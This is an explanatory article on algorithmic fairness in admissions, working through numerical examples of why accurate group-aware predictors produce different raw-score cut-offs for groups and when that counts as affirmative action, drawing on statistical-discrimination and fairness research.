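# Why accurate predictors set different admission cut-offs for different groups, and when this is read as affirmative action

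## Predictions, base rates and cut-offs

Colleges, banks, employers and courts have to make decisions about people before they know the outcome they care about. A college, for example, admits students years before they can graduate. Many of these institutions use a predictor, a rule that estimates the chance or level of the later outcome from what they know about a person. The rule can be a simple formula based on one exam mark or a machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs.

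Suppose a college builds such a predictor with accuracy as its only goal. Nobody sets a target for any group or wants to help or harm one. The system may still require a mark of 70 from applicants in one group and 60 from applicants in another. An applicant from the first group who is rejected with a 65 will see favouritism, and the public may well call the result affirmative action. The college can answer that a 65 supports different predictions in different groups, and that its system only took account of this. Who is right depends largely on what each side is comparing.

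### A small example

Suppose a course has 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. If the college admitted everyone, 60 from group A and 30 from group B would graduate. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome being predicted, so the base rates here are 60% and 30%. Graduation is the label, the recorded outcome used to train the predictor. The builders take it from earlier students whose results are already known.

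All 200 sit an exam with three grades, and the exam works identically in both groups. Of the people who would graduate, 50% get a High, 40% a Middle and 10% a Low. Of the people who would not, 10% get a High, 40% a Middle and 50% a Low. Counting heads gives this:

| Exam grade | Group A: applicants | Would graduate | Predicted chance | Group B: applicants | Would graduate | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
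| High | 34 | 30 | 88% | 22 | 15 | 68% |
| Middle | 40 | 24 | 60% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Low | 26 | 6 | 23% | 38 | 3 | 8% |

The predicted chance is the second number divided by the first. A Middle is equally common among future graduates and future dropouts, so it is not evidence for either outcome, and the predicted chance for anyone who gets one is their group's base rate. A High is strong evidence of graduating, but B applicants start from a lower base rate, so it raises their predicted chance to 68%, compared with 88% for A applicants.

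To turn predictions into decisions, the college needs a cut-off. If it regards a wrong admission and a wrong rejection as equally bad, it will make the fewest mistakes by admitting everyone whose predicted chance of success is above 50%. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, call a single threshold of this kind optimal when no fairness constraint applies. They also prove that when the number of places is fixed, filling them from the highest score down gives the largest share of successes among those admitted.

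In the example, the 50% cut-off admits As with a Middle or a High, and Bs only with a High. This gets 152 of the 200 decisions right, compared with 144 if everyone needs a High and 136 if everyone needs at least a Middle. So a system that only maximises correct decisions will set a different minimum grade for each group.

This predictor is group-aware, meaning that it uses the applicant's group as an input. A group-blind predictor uses only the grade. It would pool the 80 applicants with a Middle, of whom 36 would graduate, and give each of them a 45% chance. That is too low for the As, 60% of whom graduate, and too high for the Bs, 30% of whom do. Statisticians call it underprediction when a group does better than a single formula fitted to everyone implies, and overprediction when it does worse.

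All of this assumes that the label is accurate. In the example, the label is exactly what the college wants to know, but real labels are often proxies. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in selective college admissions, with models that drew on the admission patterns of earlier cohorts. A score built on past admissions predicts what the admissions staff would do, including any preferences they had, rather than how the student would fare. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use the term label bias for cases where the record captures the outcome imperfectly. A predictor can match a biased label very well and still predict the actual outcome poorly.

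### One rule, two scales

The college ended up with a cut-off of a 50% predicted chance for everyone, which corresponds to a raw score (the exam grade) of Middle for group A and High for group B. Both descriptions of the rule are accurate, but it looks equal when stated as a predicted chance and unequal when stated as a raw score.

A college that admits everyone with a Middle or better applies the same cut-off to both groups' marks but different cut-offs to their predicted chances of graduating. The weakest students it admits from group A have a 60% chance of graduating, and the weakest from group B have a 30% chance. Whenever the same mark goes with a different chance of success in each group, a college that sets equal cut-offs on one scale will generally set unequal cut-offs on the other. If it equalises the predicted chances, the gap between the groups' cut-off marks depends on the gap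 in base rates and on how informative the exam is.

In most disputes about group-specific cut-offs, the two sides are using different scales, often without saying so, and they can keep disagreeing even when they accept every number in the table. Someone who complains that their group needed a higher mark is comparing raw-score cut-offs, while someone who replies that everyone faced the same standard is comparing predicted-outcome cut-offs.

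Corbett-Davies and Goel favor the predicted scale, at least as a starting point. They argue that the decision-maker should first make the most accurate estimates possible, using group membership if that helps, then choose an acceptable level of risk and hold everyone to it. They allow exceptions, and accept, for instance, that different standards for different groups could be justified because a diverse student body may benefit all students.

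### Error rates and calibration

An applicant who would have graduated has little reason to care about the system's overall accuracy. Of the 40 applicants in group B with a Middle grade, 12 would have graduated, and the 50% rule rejects all 12. The same rule admits all 24 applicants in group A who have a Middle grade and would have graduated.

Two measures capture this complaint. The true positive rate is the share of people who would succeed whom the rule admits. The false positive rate is the share of people who would not succeed whom the rule admits anyway. Here are both, for the 50% rule and for the uniform grade, together with the success rate among those admitted:

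| | 50% chance for all: A | 50% chance for all: B | Middle or better for all: A | Middle or better for all: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Success rate among those admitted | 73% | 68% | 73% | 44% |
| Predicted chance of the weakest person admitted | 60% | 68% | 60% | 30% |

The uniform grade equalises both error rates because the exam in this example works the same way in both groups. It does so by admitting some Bs, most of whom will not finish.

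A third measure, calibration, applies to predictions, not decisions. A predictor is calibrated within groups if people in each group succeed at the rate it predicts. For example, 60% of the As given a 60% chance succeed, and so do 60% of the Bs given that chance. The group-aware predictor above is calibrated by construction, and the group-blind one is not. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain why people want this property. Without it, two applicants from different groups with the same score have different actual chances of success, so whoever uses the scores has an incentive to treat them differently.

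Calibration does not guarantee fair decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores borrowers on their neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If minority and majority borrowers in each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier neighbourhoods.

These measures cannot all be equal at once when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Kleinberg and his colleagues proved that, under these conditions, a score calibrated within each group cannot also give the groups the same average score among people who will succeed and the same average among people who will not. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) likewise shows that, for yes-or-no decisions, the true and false positive rates cannot both match across groups if those admitted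 succeed at the same rate in each group.

Smola and Smola (2026) point out in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers on educational and employment tests had run into the same conflict in the 1960s and 1970s. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) measure the size of the conflict with a weighted sum of the departures from calibration and from equal average scores. For a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated over the whole population, this sum equals the predictor's mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups divide between successes and failures. A more accurate exam therefore reduces the conflict, even if the base rates stay the same.

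The success rates in the last two rows of the table can mislead readers about the standard a college applied. The marginal applicant, the one just at the cut-off, is a much better guide. Under the 50% rule, the weakest A admitted had a 60% chance of success and the weakest B had 68%, so the college did not go easier on the Bs. The admitted As still succeed more often, 73% against 68%, because more of them are far above the cut-off.

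### What counts as affirmative action

From here on, "affirmative action" means a rule that accepts a lower predicted outcome from a disadvantaged group, unless the context indicates a wider sense. This narrow meaning is the useful one for discussing cut-offs.

The narrow meaning of "affirmative action" sometimes differs from ordinary usage. Suppose group A is disadvantaged. The accuracy-only rule admits As with a lower grade than Bs, which a newspaper would probably call affirmative action. Under the narrow meaning it isn't, because everyone needs the same predicted chance. Now suppose group B is disadvantaged instead. A uniform pass mark of Middle accepts Bs with a predicted chance of 30% but no As below 60%, so it is affirmative action under the narrow meaning, though hardly anyone would call it that.

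In public usage, "affirmative action" has a much wider meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action* (2001) defines it as positive steps to increase the representation of women and minorities in areas that have historically excluded them, and treats preferential selection as the form that causes the controversy. *Reconciling Concern for Fair Equality of Opportunity and Strong Affirmative Action* separates a weak kind, such as targeted recruitment and wider advertising of jobs, from a strong kind that goes further. The weak kind need not change any cut-off. In American law, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 let federal courts order violators to take "affirmative action" as a remedy, and President Johnson's Executive Order 11246 of 1965 required federal contractors to take affirmative action to ensure they did not discriminate.

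Economists' models arrive at something close to the narrow meaning in a different way. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) surveys models that represent affirmative action as a quota requiring an employer to place the same share of each group in the better job. If a smaller share of one group has the skills, the employer can comply only by lowering the standard for that group or raising it for the other.

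Some critics see affirmative action in fairness measures themselves. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes this critique, which it calls "latent affirmative action", as the claim that any definition of fairness between groups gives some group an advantage because base rates differ. Its example is a calibrated risk score with a different threshold for each group, so that two people equally likely to reoffend are classified differently. The label fits this case, at least where the advantage goes to a disadvantaged group, because the thresholds differ on the scale of predicted risk. It does not fit a predictor whose marks differ between groups while its cut-off on the predicted chance stays the same.

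Whether a college should accept a lower predicted outcome is a moral question that error rates cannot settle. In *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish several views of equal opportunity. On the narrow view, a decision-maker should treat people alike if they are now alike in the ways that matter for the task, which supports a single cut-off for predicted outcomes. On what they call the middle view, a college should discount differences that past injustice produced and judge applicants partly by the chances they had. This can justify admitting someone with a lower predicted outcome. They note that, taken to its extreme, the middle view would require a bank to make a large loan to someone who cannot repay it, because that person could have repaid it in a more just world. They find the view more reasonable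 in hiring, particularly for skills that an employer could teach on the job.

### Statistical discrimination

Economists call this mechanism statistical discrimination, which means treating people differently by group because the group carries information about an outcome, rather than out of dislike. A car insurer does this when it charges men more because they have more accidents. The term was in use by 1970, when the economist Michael Piore applied it to employers who reject candidates for lacking traits that tend to go with good performance. Phelps (1972) set out the best-known model of it in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*.

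In that model, an employer uses a worker's test score to estimate the worker's true skill. The best estimate is a weighted average of the worker's score and the average of the worker's group, with more weight on the group average when the test is less reliable. Two workers with the same score can therefore get different estimates and different pay.

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, objected that this was not economic discrimination, because each worker in the model earns what the employer can correctly expect them to produce. They argued that it counts as discrimination only if the word means different pay for the same test score, even though the score matters only as a sign of skill. This is the same dispute over the two scales, applied to wages instead of admissions. They also questioned the complaint that statistical discrimination judges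 people by their group and not by their own characteristics, asking whether a test score is a person's own characteristic or just puts them in the group of people with that score.

The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote about the subject at around the same time as Phelps, but as Fang and Moro explain, the two theories differ on where the gap between groups comes from. Phelps took the gap as given. In Arrow's version, the groups start out identical and employers' beliefs create the gap. Workers who expect little return on training do less of it, so the employers turn out to be right. A predictor trained on data from such a market could be perfectly accurate about a difference in base rates that earlier decisions had helped to produce.

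## A two-group entrance exam worked through in numbers

Bayes' rule determines how a difference in base rates affects an accurate predictor's estimates, whatever caused the difference. In the three-grade exam, one rule produced two cut-offs, but three grades are too coarse to measure the distance between them. An exam with numerical marks gives an exact formula for that distance.

Suppose the marks of applicants who would succeed on the course are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The marks of applicants who would not succeed are also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation but a mean of 50. This is true in both groups, so applicants with the same eventual outcome have the same chance of any given mark, whichever group they belong to. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share of applicants who would succeed, which is 50% in group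 A and 20% in group B.

### From a mark to a predicted chance

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and a 20% chance is odds of 1/4. The rule is:

odds given the mark = odds before the mark × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a mark is among people who would succeed than among people who would not. At a mark of x, the height of the first bell curve is proportional to e^(−(x − 60)²/200), and the height of the second is proportional to e^(−(x − 50)²/200). Dividing the first by the second cancels the x² terms and leaves e^((x − 55)/10). A mark of 55, halfway between the two means, has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way. Each 10 marks above that multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

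| Mark | Likelihood ratio | Predicted chance, group A | Predicted chance, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.37 | 27% | 8% |
| 55 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 61.2 | 1.86 | 65% | 32% |
| 68.9 | 4 | 80% | 50% |
| 75 | 7.4 | 88% | 65% |

The most accurate rule again admits anyone with a predicted chance of at least 50%, which means odds of at least 1. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) rewrites this rule in terms of the logarithm of the odds. That is convenient here, because on a logarithmic scale the base rate and the mark simply add up. If p is the base rate, setting the odds to 1 and solving for the mark gives:

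cut-off = 55 + 10 × ln((1 − p)/p)

For group A, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off is 55. For group B, the logarithm is ln 4, or 1.386, which raises the cut-off by 13.9 marks to 68.9, although nobody chose that difference.

The 10 in front of the logarithm is the square of the spread divided by the distance between the two means, here 100/10. It is larger when the exam is less informative. If the spread were 5 instead of 10, it would drop to 2.5 and group B's cut-off would fall to 58.5. The two cut-offs converge as the exam becomes perfectly accurate. If the exam were almost uninformative, B's cut-off would be higher than any mark that anyone obtains.

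The college may well think one kind of mistake is worse than the other. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) gives the general threshold on the predicted chance as a ratio based on how bad each error is. If a wrong admission is four times as bad as a wrong rejection, the threshold becomes 80%, and the cut-offs rise to 68.9 for A and 82.7 for B. Both rise by the same amount, so the gap is still 13.9. In this exam, the gap depends only on the base rates and the quality of the exam, not on how strict the college is.

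### Three rules for the same applicants

Two obvious alternatives to the accurate rule use a single cut-off for everyone. The first is the best group-blind rule. If the groups are the same size, the pooled base rate is 35%, and the formula gives a cut-off of 61.2. The second applies group A's cut-off of 55 to both groups.

| | Accurate, group-aware | Best group-blind | Mark of 55 for all |
|---|---|---|---|
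| Cut-off mark, A / B | 55 / 68.9 | 61.2 / 61.2 | 55 / 55 |
| Predicted chance at the cut-off, A / B | 50% / 50% | 65% / 32% | 50% / 20% |
| True positive rate, A / B | 69% / 19% | 45% / 45% | 69% / 69% |
| False positive rate, A / B | 31% / 3% | 13% / 13% | 31% / 31% |
| Correct decisions, both groups together | 75% | 72% | 69% |

Ignoring the group lowers overall accuracy by about three percentage points. In group A, the share of correct decisions drops from 69% to 66%, because the cut-off is now too high and the college turns away applicants who would probably succeed. In group B, it drops from 81% to 79%, because the cut-off is too low.

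The accurate rule's 81% for group B is barely better than the 80% a college would get by rejecting every B applicant without reading an exam paper, since 80% of them would not succeed. Out of 1,000 Bs, of whom 200 would succeed, the rule admits about 61. Of those, 38 succeed, so the rule rejects the other 162 who would have succeeded. Out of 1,000 As, it admits 346 of the 500 who would succeed.

The base rates do not have to be this far apart. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with base rates of 50% and 30%, in which a positive prediction labels someone as high risk. Both groups start with the same threshold on a calibrated score. Lowering the 30% group's threshold until the false positive rates match reduces overall accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9%.

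Sharma and colleagues show that, for normally distributed marks, three things must match across the groups if the accuracy-maximising rule is to give both the same true positive rate however the college weighs the two errors. These are the distance between successes and failures, measured in spreads, the ratio of the successes' spread to the failures' spread, and the odds of success. The exam here meets the two conditions on marks but not the one on odds, which are 1 in group A and 1/4 in group B.

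Each of these rules can be called preferential on one of the two scales. The accurate rule admits an A with 56 marks and a 52% predicted chance of success, but rejects a B with 60 marks and a 29% chance. A cut-off of 55 for everyone admits Bs with a 20% chance and rejects As with a 49% chance. If group B is the disadvantaged one, both the common cut-off and the group-blind rule are affirmative action in the narrow sense.

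### When the exam understates one group

So far, the accurate rule has set a higher cut-off for the group with the lower base rate. If that group is also the disadvantaged one, the result does not look like affirmative action. Accuracy alone can give such a group a lower cut-off only if some other factor outweighs the effect of its lower base rate.

A biased exam can do it. Suppose that Bs get d marks fewer than As with the same prospects, perhaps because the questions assume something that schools in group A teach and schools in group B do not. B's two bell curves then move down to means of 60 − d and 50 − d. The halfway point moves with them, and the formula for group B becomes:

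cut-off = 55 − d + 10 × ln((1 − p)/p)

Each mark of bias lowers group B's cut-off by one mark. The table shows B's cut-off for several base rates and sizes of bias, with group A's cut-off fixed at 55.

| Group B's base rate | No bias | 5 marks | 10 marks | 15 marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68.9 | 63.9 | 58.9 | 53.9 |
| 40% | 59.1 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 44.1 |
| 50% | 55 | 50 | 45 | 40 |

With a base rate of 20%, group B gets the lower cut-off only if the exam scores its members more than 13.9 marks too low, which is nearly one and a half times the spread of the marks. With a base rate of 40%, a bias of more than 4.1 marks is enough. If the two groups have equal base rates, any bias against group B is enough.

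With a base rate of 40% and a bias of 10 marks, purely accurate prediction looks like affirmative action. The college admits Bs from 49.1 marks and As from 55, so dozens of Bs get in with lower marks than an A who is rejected with 54. Yet the weakest person admitted from each group has a 50% chance of success, so this is not affirmative action in the narrow sense. A uniform cut-off of 55 would be harsher on group B, because a B with 55 marks has a 64% chance of success.

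Retakes can create such a bias. *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (2026) models how retaking a test and combining the results affect the scores applicants submit. Among equally qualified applicants, those from the wealthier cohort tend to submit higher scores. The paper proposes subtracting a group-specific penalty from the submitted score so that qualified applicants from each cohort have the same chance of rejection, which is a different aim from accuracy. It acknowledges that explicit penalties by group raise legal concerns about unequal treatment.

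A college that knows the size of the bias can easily correct for it. Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, model a college that forms the best estimate of each applicant's skill from their group and several imperfect measures. A constant bias in any measure cancels out of the estimate. They compare this to how real colleges read applications in context, for example by checking how many advanced courses the applicant's school offered. Aigner and Cain had made the same point in a footnote, calling a constant bias in the test "inconsequential" because an employer could add the missing marks back.

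The entrance exam's bias against Bs, d, is harmless only if somebody knows about it. A predictor learns the size of d from earlier students' later results, so those results must be free of the same bias. If the course ends in an exam that also understates Bs' ability, some Bs who mastered the material will fail it. The predictor will then underestimate both B's base rate and d, and will set B's cut-off too high.

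### Conditions for a difference

An accurate predictor sets different raw-score cut-offs for different groups when three conditions hold. The predictor must have the applicant's group as an input or be able to infer it. The exam must be imperfect. The group must also still help predict the outcome once the mark and everything else the predictor uses are known.

The last of these matters most. If an exam measured prospects perfectly, knowing an applicant's group would add no information. *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (Kannan, Roth and Ziani, 2018) uses this case as its benchmark: when exam scores reveal students' qualifications without noise, a college can set one cut-off for both groups and a later employer has no reason to look at group membership. But an exam can be imperfect because of bias as well as noise. If it ranked applicants correctly within each group but took 10 marks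 off every B, the college would still need two cut-offs.

A predictor can sometimes infer a person's group even when the group is removed from the data. Suppose 60% of group B and 10% of group A live in a particular district. An address there is six times as common among Bs, and Bayes' rule converts that ratio into a probability of membership, just as it converted marks into a chance of success. An applicant from the district has an 86% chance of being a B if the groups are equally large, but a 40% chance if only a tenth of all applicants are Bs. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) uses this calculation to detect combinations of features that reveal a person's group.

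In the exam with equal groups, suppose the address matters only as a sign of the group. A predictor given the mark and the address would then estimate a base rate of 24% for people from the district and 41% for everyone else. The cut-offs would be 66.4 marks inside the district and 58.7 outside, compared with 68.9 for Bs and 55 for As if the predictor had the group itself. So a good proxy reproduces much of the gap, but As who live in the district need 66.4 marks instead of 55, and Bs who live elsewhere need only 58.7 instead of 68.9.

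Different base rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for different cut-offs. The biased exam led to different cut-offs even though the groups had equal base rates. When base rates do differ, the cut-offs can still be the same, because other features may account for the whole gap in base rates.

Suppose some applicants have taken a preparatory course. In both groups, 60% of those who took it would succeed, compared with 10% of those who did not. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B took the course, the base rates are 50% and 20%, as before. Marks also depend on the eventual outcome in the same way as before. An accurate predictor given each applicant's mark and whether they took the course will set a cut-off of 50.9 for people who took it and 77.0 for people who did not. Giving the predictor the applicant's group as well changes nothing, because a B who took the course has the same prospects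 as an A who took it. There are therefore no group-specific cut-offs, even though the gap in base rates is unchanged.

*Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) proves a general version as Proposition 2. A lender estimates applicants' ability to repay, A, from financial data X, and calls the estimate the score S. The key assumption is that the data explain the average difference between the groups, so adding the group G to X does not change expected ability: E[A | X, G] = E[A | X] = S. By the law of iterated expectations, E[A | S, G] = S. A score of 70 therefore means an expected ability of 70 in either group, and a lender who can see the group will choose the same cut-off as one who cannot.

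The assumption fails whenever the data leave out something that differs between the groups and affects the outcome, and data usually leave out a great deal. It has to be checked in each case by comparing the later results of people from different groups who had the same score.

Even where it holds, the groups' error rates can differ. In the example with the preparatory course, the accurate rule admits 79% of the As who would succeed and 51% of the Bs who would, because more of the able Bs never took the course. Reich finds the same pattern in US Census survey data, using a model that predicts whether people pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills from only their assets, debts and income. At every cut-off, the model approves a smaller share of the reliable payers among people with at most a high-school education than among people with more. Reich attributes this to uncertainty, because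 an imprecise score pulls people towards the average of others with similar data, which hurts able people from a group with a lower average. Better data about that group can therefore raise its true positive rate without giving it a lower cut-off.

When the exam has only a few grades, groups with different predicted chances can still have the same cut-off. In the earlier three-grade exam, base rates of 60% and 55% would put a Middle above the 50% threshold in both groups, so the minimum grade would be the same even though every predicted chance differed.

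### Ability on a continuous scale

Success and failure are a crude way to describe a student. Many colleges and most employers care about how well someone will do, and for that the natural model is Phelps's weighted average, which Aigner and Cain wrote out in full. True ability is normally distributed around the group's mean, and the mark is that ability plus random error. The best estimate is:

estimated ability = r × mark + (1 − r) × group mean

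Test theorists call this Kelley's formula. The weight r is the exam's reliability, the share of the variation in marks within a group that comes from real differences in ability. If r = 1, the estimate equals the applicant's mark, and if r = 0, it equals the group mean. For values in between, the estimate shrinks towards the group mean, because an unusually high mark is more likely to include good luck than bad luck.

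If the college requires the same estimated ability from everyone, solving for the mark gives a gap in cut-offs of:

(1 − r)/r × the gap in group means

Suppose mean ability is 60 in group A and 50 in group B, and the college wants an estimated ability of 65.

| | r = 0.8: A | r = 0.8: B | r = 0.5: A | r = 0.5: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated ability of someone with 70 marks | 68 | 66 | 65 | 60 |
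| Mark needed for an estimate of 65 | 66.25 | 68.75 | 70 | 80 |

With a reliability of 0.8, the gap in cut-offs is a quarter of the gap in means, or 2.5 marks. With a reliability of 0.5, the two gaps are equal, at 10 marks. If the exam is reliable, a group with a much lower average can face only a slightly higher cut-off.

Aigner and Cain denied that different pay for the same score is economic discrimination. They also wrote that if the groups really do differ in average ability, paying the same wage for the same score "would manifestly be discrimination" against the group with the higher average. But they cautioned that a difference in average ability may itself result from discrimination before people enter the labour market, for instance in schooling, and that paying people what the employer expects them to produce is not necessarily good social policy.

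They also showed that the formula gives different estimates, on average, to two people with the same true ability if their groups have different means. If a member of A and a member of B both have a true ability of 70, their estimates will average 68 and 66 with the better exam, and 65 and 60 with the worse one. This is the same problem as the unequal true positive rates, and a more reliable exam again reduces it.

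As before, if the exam understates Bs' ability by d marks, their cut-off falls by d. But colleges observe only the gap in average marks, say 10, which can be part ability and part bias. If the exam's reliability r is 0.8, Bs need 2.5 more marks than As when the whole gap is ability, and 10 fewer when it is all bias. The cut-offs are equal when bias makes up a share 1 − r of the observed gap, which is 2 marks out of 10 at a reliability of 0.8 and 5 at 0.5. If bias is any larger, accuracy alone gives the lower-scoring group a lower cut-off. A more reliable exam therefore needs less bias to produce this result. A college cannot tell from average marks how much of the gap is bias, so it also needs to know how its students did later.

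### Unequal reliability

An exam can also be more reliable for one group than for another. Suppose both groups have a mean ability of 50, but the exam's reliability is 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B. A college that requires an estimated ability of 60 will set cut-offs of 62.5 for A and 70 for B. A college that requires only 45 will set them at 43.75 and 40. Because B's marks are less reliable, the college's estimates for B stay closer to the mean, so B's cut-off is higher than A's when the required ability is above 50 and lower when it is below 50.

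Phelps had assumed that the test was more reliable for Black workers than for white workers. Aigner and Cain found this assumption unappealing, and cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, the main US college entrance exam, predicted college grades less reliably for Black students. In an extreme case they described, the test is perfect for one group and worthless for the other, and an employer hires only people whose expected productivity is above the common average. The employer then hires half of the first group and none of the second, although the two groups have identical abilities.

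Garg and colleagues build their analysis on this effect. In their model, the groups have the same distribution of true skill, the school admits fewer than half of its applicants, and the information about group B is noisier. As a result, Bs make up a smaller share of admitted students than of applicants, very able Bs are less likely to get in than equally able As, and admitted Bs are less skilled on average than admitted As.

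If true ability has a spread of 10, the estimates have a spread of 10 times the square root of the reliability, which is 8.9 for group A and 7.1 for group B. The estimates for Bs bunch closer to the average, so only 8% of Bs have an estimate above 60, compared with about 13% of As. The school could correct a constant bias by adding marks, but it cannot correct this gap that way because it does not know which Bs it has underestimated. It needs more information about them. This is why Garg and colleagues warn that dropping a test can hurt the group the change was meant to help, if the test gave the school more information about that group than letters and transcripts could. But requiring a test excludes people who have no access to it, and either effect can be larger.

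Aigner and Cain also considered an employer who dislikes uncertainty. This employer lowers each estimate of ability according to its uncertainty, so the deduction is larger for the group with the less reliable test. Members of that group then need a higher estimated ability to get the same job or wage, so the difference appears on the predicted scale too. This goes beyond accurate prediction, because the employer is giving up some expected ability to reduce risk. Aigner and Cain doubted that this could explain much of the actual wage gap, partly because large firms can spread such risks over many workers.

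### What an equal mark passes on

A college might accept some loss of accuracy and use the same cut-off for everyone, to try to end the different treatment of groups. Kannan and colleagues modelled what happens next. In their model, a college admits students on a noisy exam and gives them noisy grades, and an employer then hires using everything it can observe. The exam is unbiased and works equally well for both groups, but the groups' distributions of ability differ.

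With a single exam cut-off, equally able applicants have the same chance of admission. But because the exam is imperfect, admitted students from the group with the lower mean are still less able on average. A rational employer will therefore want higher college grades from that group, and so will apply the different standards that the college avoided.

Kannan and colleagues prove that the college can prevent this by adjusting its admission cut-offs if there is one employer whose hiring standard it knows. With a range of employers and grades that carry any information, no cut-offs will make every employer indifferent to group membership if the groups' distributions of ability differ. If the college reports no grades and sets a single, high enough entry mark, every graduate is worth hiring, so employers have no reason to consider group membership. Some top business schools withhold grades,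 but a less selective college could not rely on this approach.

### A fixed number of places

Most selective colleges have a fixed number of places to fill, so they cannot admit everyone whose predicted chance of success is above 50%. Admitting applicants from the highest predicted chance down still gives the most expected successes, because swapping an admitted applicant for a rejected one with a lower chance reduces the expected total.

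In the exam with base rates of 50% for group A and 20% for group B, and 1,000 applicants in each group, a college that admits everyone with at least 61.2 marks fills about 488 places. The weakest B it admits has a 32% chance of success, while the strongest A it rejects has a 65% chance. Giving the B's place to the A keeps the number of students the same and raises the expected number of successes by about 0.33. The college can repeat the exchange with the next pair. Each swap lowers A's cut-off a little and raises B's, so the gain shrinks, reaching zero when the marginal applicants in both groups have the same predicted chance of success. Under any rule that sets different cut-offs in predicted chance for the two groups, a swap like this would increase the expected number of successes.

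The swaps end when the predicted chance of success at both cut-offs is about 54%, which puts the cut-offs at 56.6 for A and 70.5 for B. Of the 488 students admitted, about 345 now succeed instead of 317. The gap between the cut-offs is 13.9 marks, as it was without a limit on places. Group B loses most of its places, going from about 195 to about 45.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) prove the general result in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They study the detention of defendants before trial, but the same mathematics applies to admissions. Suppose each admission subtracts a fixed amount c from the total number of successes. Admitting someone with a predicted chance p then adds p − c to the expected total, so the best rule admits everyone whose p is above c, whatever their group. They show that each value of c corresponds to a particular number of places,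 so the best rule for a fixed number of places is also a single threshold for everyone. By swapping people with low predictions for people with high ones, they also show that a decision-maker who insists on equal false positive rates should still use a threshold within each group, although the thresholds will generally differ.

The same holds when ability is on a continuous scale. In Garg and colleagues' model, the school fills its places with the applicants with the highest estimated skill. This sets a single cut-off for estimated skill, but the corresponding cut-off in exam marks usually differs between groups.

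The swap argument assumes that the college wants as many successes as possible and values each equally, and that one student's chances do not depend on who else is in the class. A college that cares about the make-up of the class, or values a success from group B more because it makes it easier for others to follow, would stop swapping sooner. It would deliberately accept students from group B with a lower predicted chance of success, and could calculate from the same table how many successes it was giving up.

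## US college admissions simulated with and without race

A college that gives up some expected successes for a more mixed class can tell how many it is giving up only if its predictions are right for each group. So it has to decide whether the predictor should use group membership. Many people think fairness requires leaving it out, and since a 2023 Supreme Court ruling US colleges have had to leave race out of admissions decisions. A small invented example shows how a predictor that ignores group membership can go wrong, even if the groups do equally well in the end.

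### A music test that fails some able women

*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a music course that ends in a final test. The college wants to predict who will pass it from a shorter initial test. Half of the women and half of the men have high aptitude. For both sexes, 95% of people with high aptitude pass the final test, and 5% of people with low aptitude do. All the high-aptitude men pass the initial test, but only 90% of the high-aptitude women do. Among low-aptitude applicants of either sex, 5% pass it.

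Of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 475 women and 525 men pass the initial test. Fifty of the 525 women who fail have high aptitude, but none of the 475 men who fail do. About 71 of the 525 women would pass the final test, compared with about 24 of the 475 men, so a man who fails the initial test is less likely to pass the final one than a woman who fails it.

| | Predicted chance, sex not an input | Predicted chance, sex an input |
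|---|---|---|
| Women who passed the initial test | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| Men who passed | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| Women who failed | 9.5% | 13.6% |
| Men who failed | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| Average over all women | 48% | 50% |
| Average over all men | 52% | 50% |

(Ashurst and colleagues print 1% for the men who failed, but the pass rates they assume give 5%.)

Half of each sex would pass the final test, so the labels contain no gap. The group-blind predictor still creates a gap of four percentage points, because it gives the same prediction to everyone who fails the initial test, and more women fail it. Adding sex as an input removes the gap, mainly by raising the predictions for women who failed, but it also slightly lowers them for women who passed. Ashurst and colleagues concede that an able woman who passed the initial test might find her lower prediction unfair.

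They also prove a general result. Two common ways of training a predictor, by squared error and by cross-entropy, reward it for reporting the average outcome among people with the same inputs. If the group is one of the inputs, these averages have to add up to the right total within each group:

average prediction in group a = E[ E[Y | X, a] | a ] = E[Y | a] = average outcome in group a

The best predictor that uses group membership along with the other inputs will show the same gap between groups as the outcomes themselves. A group-blind predictor can add to this gap, but does not always do so. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random models in which a blind predictor could add to the gap, and in 16% of them it added more than 0.01 on their scale.

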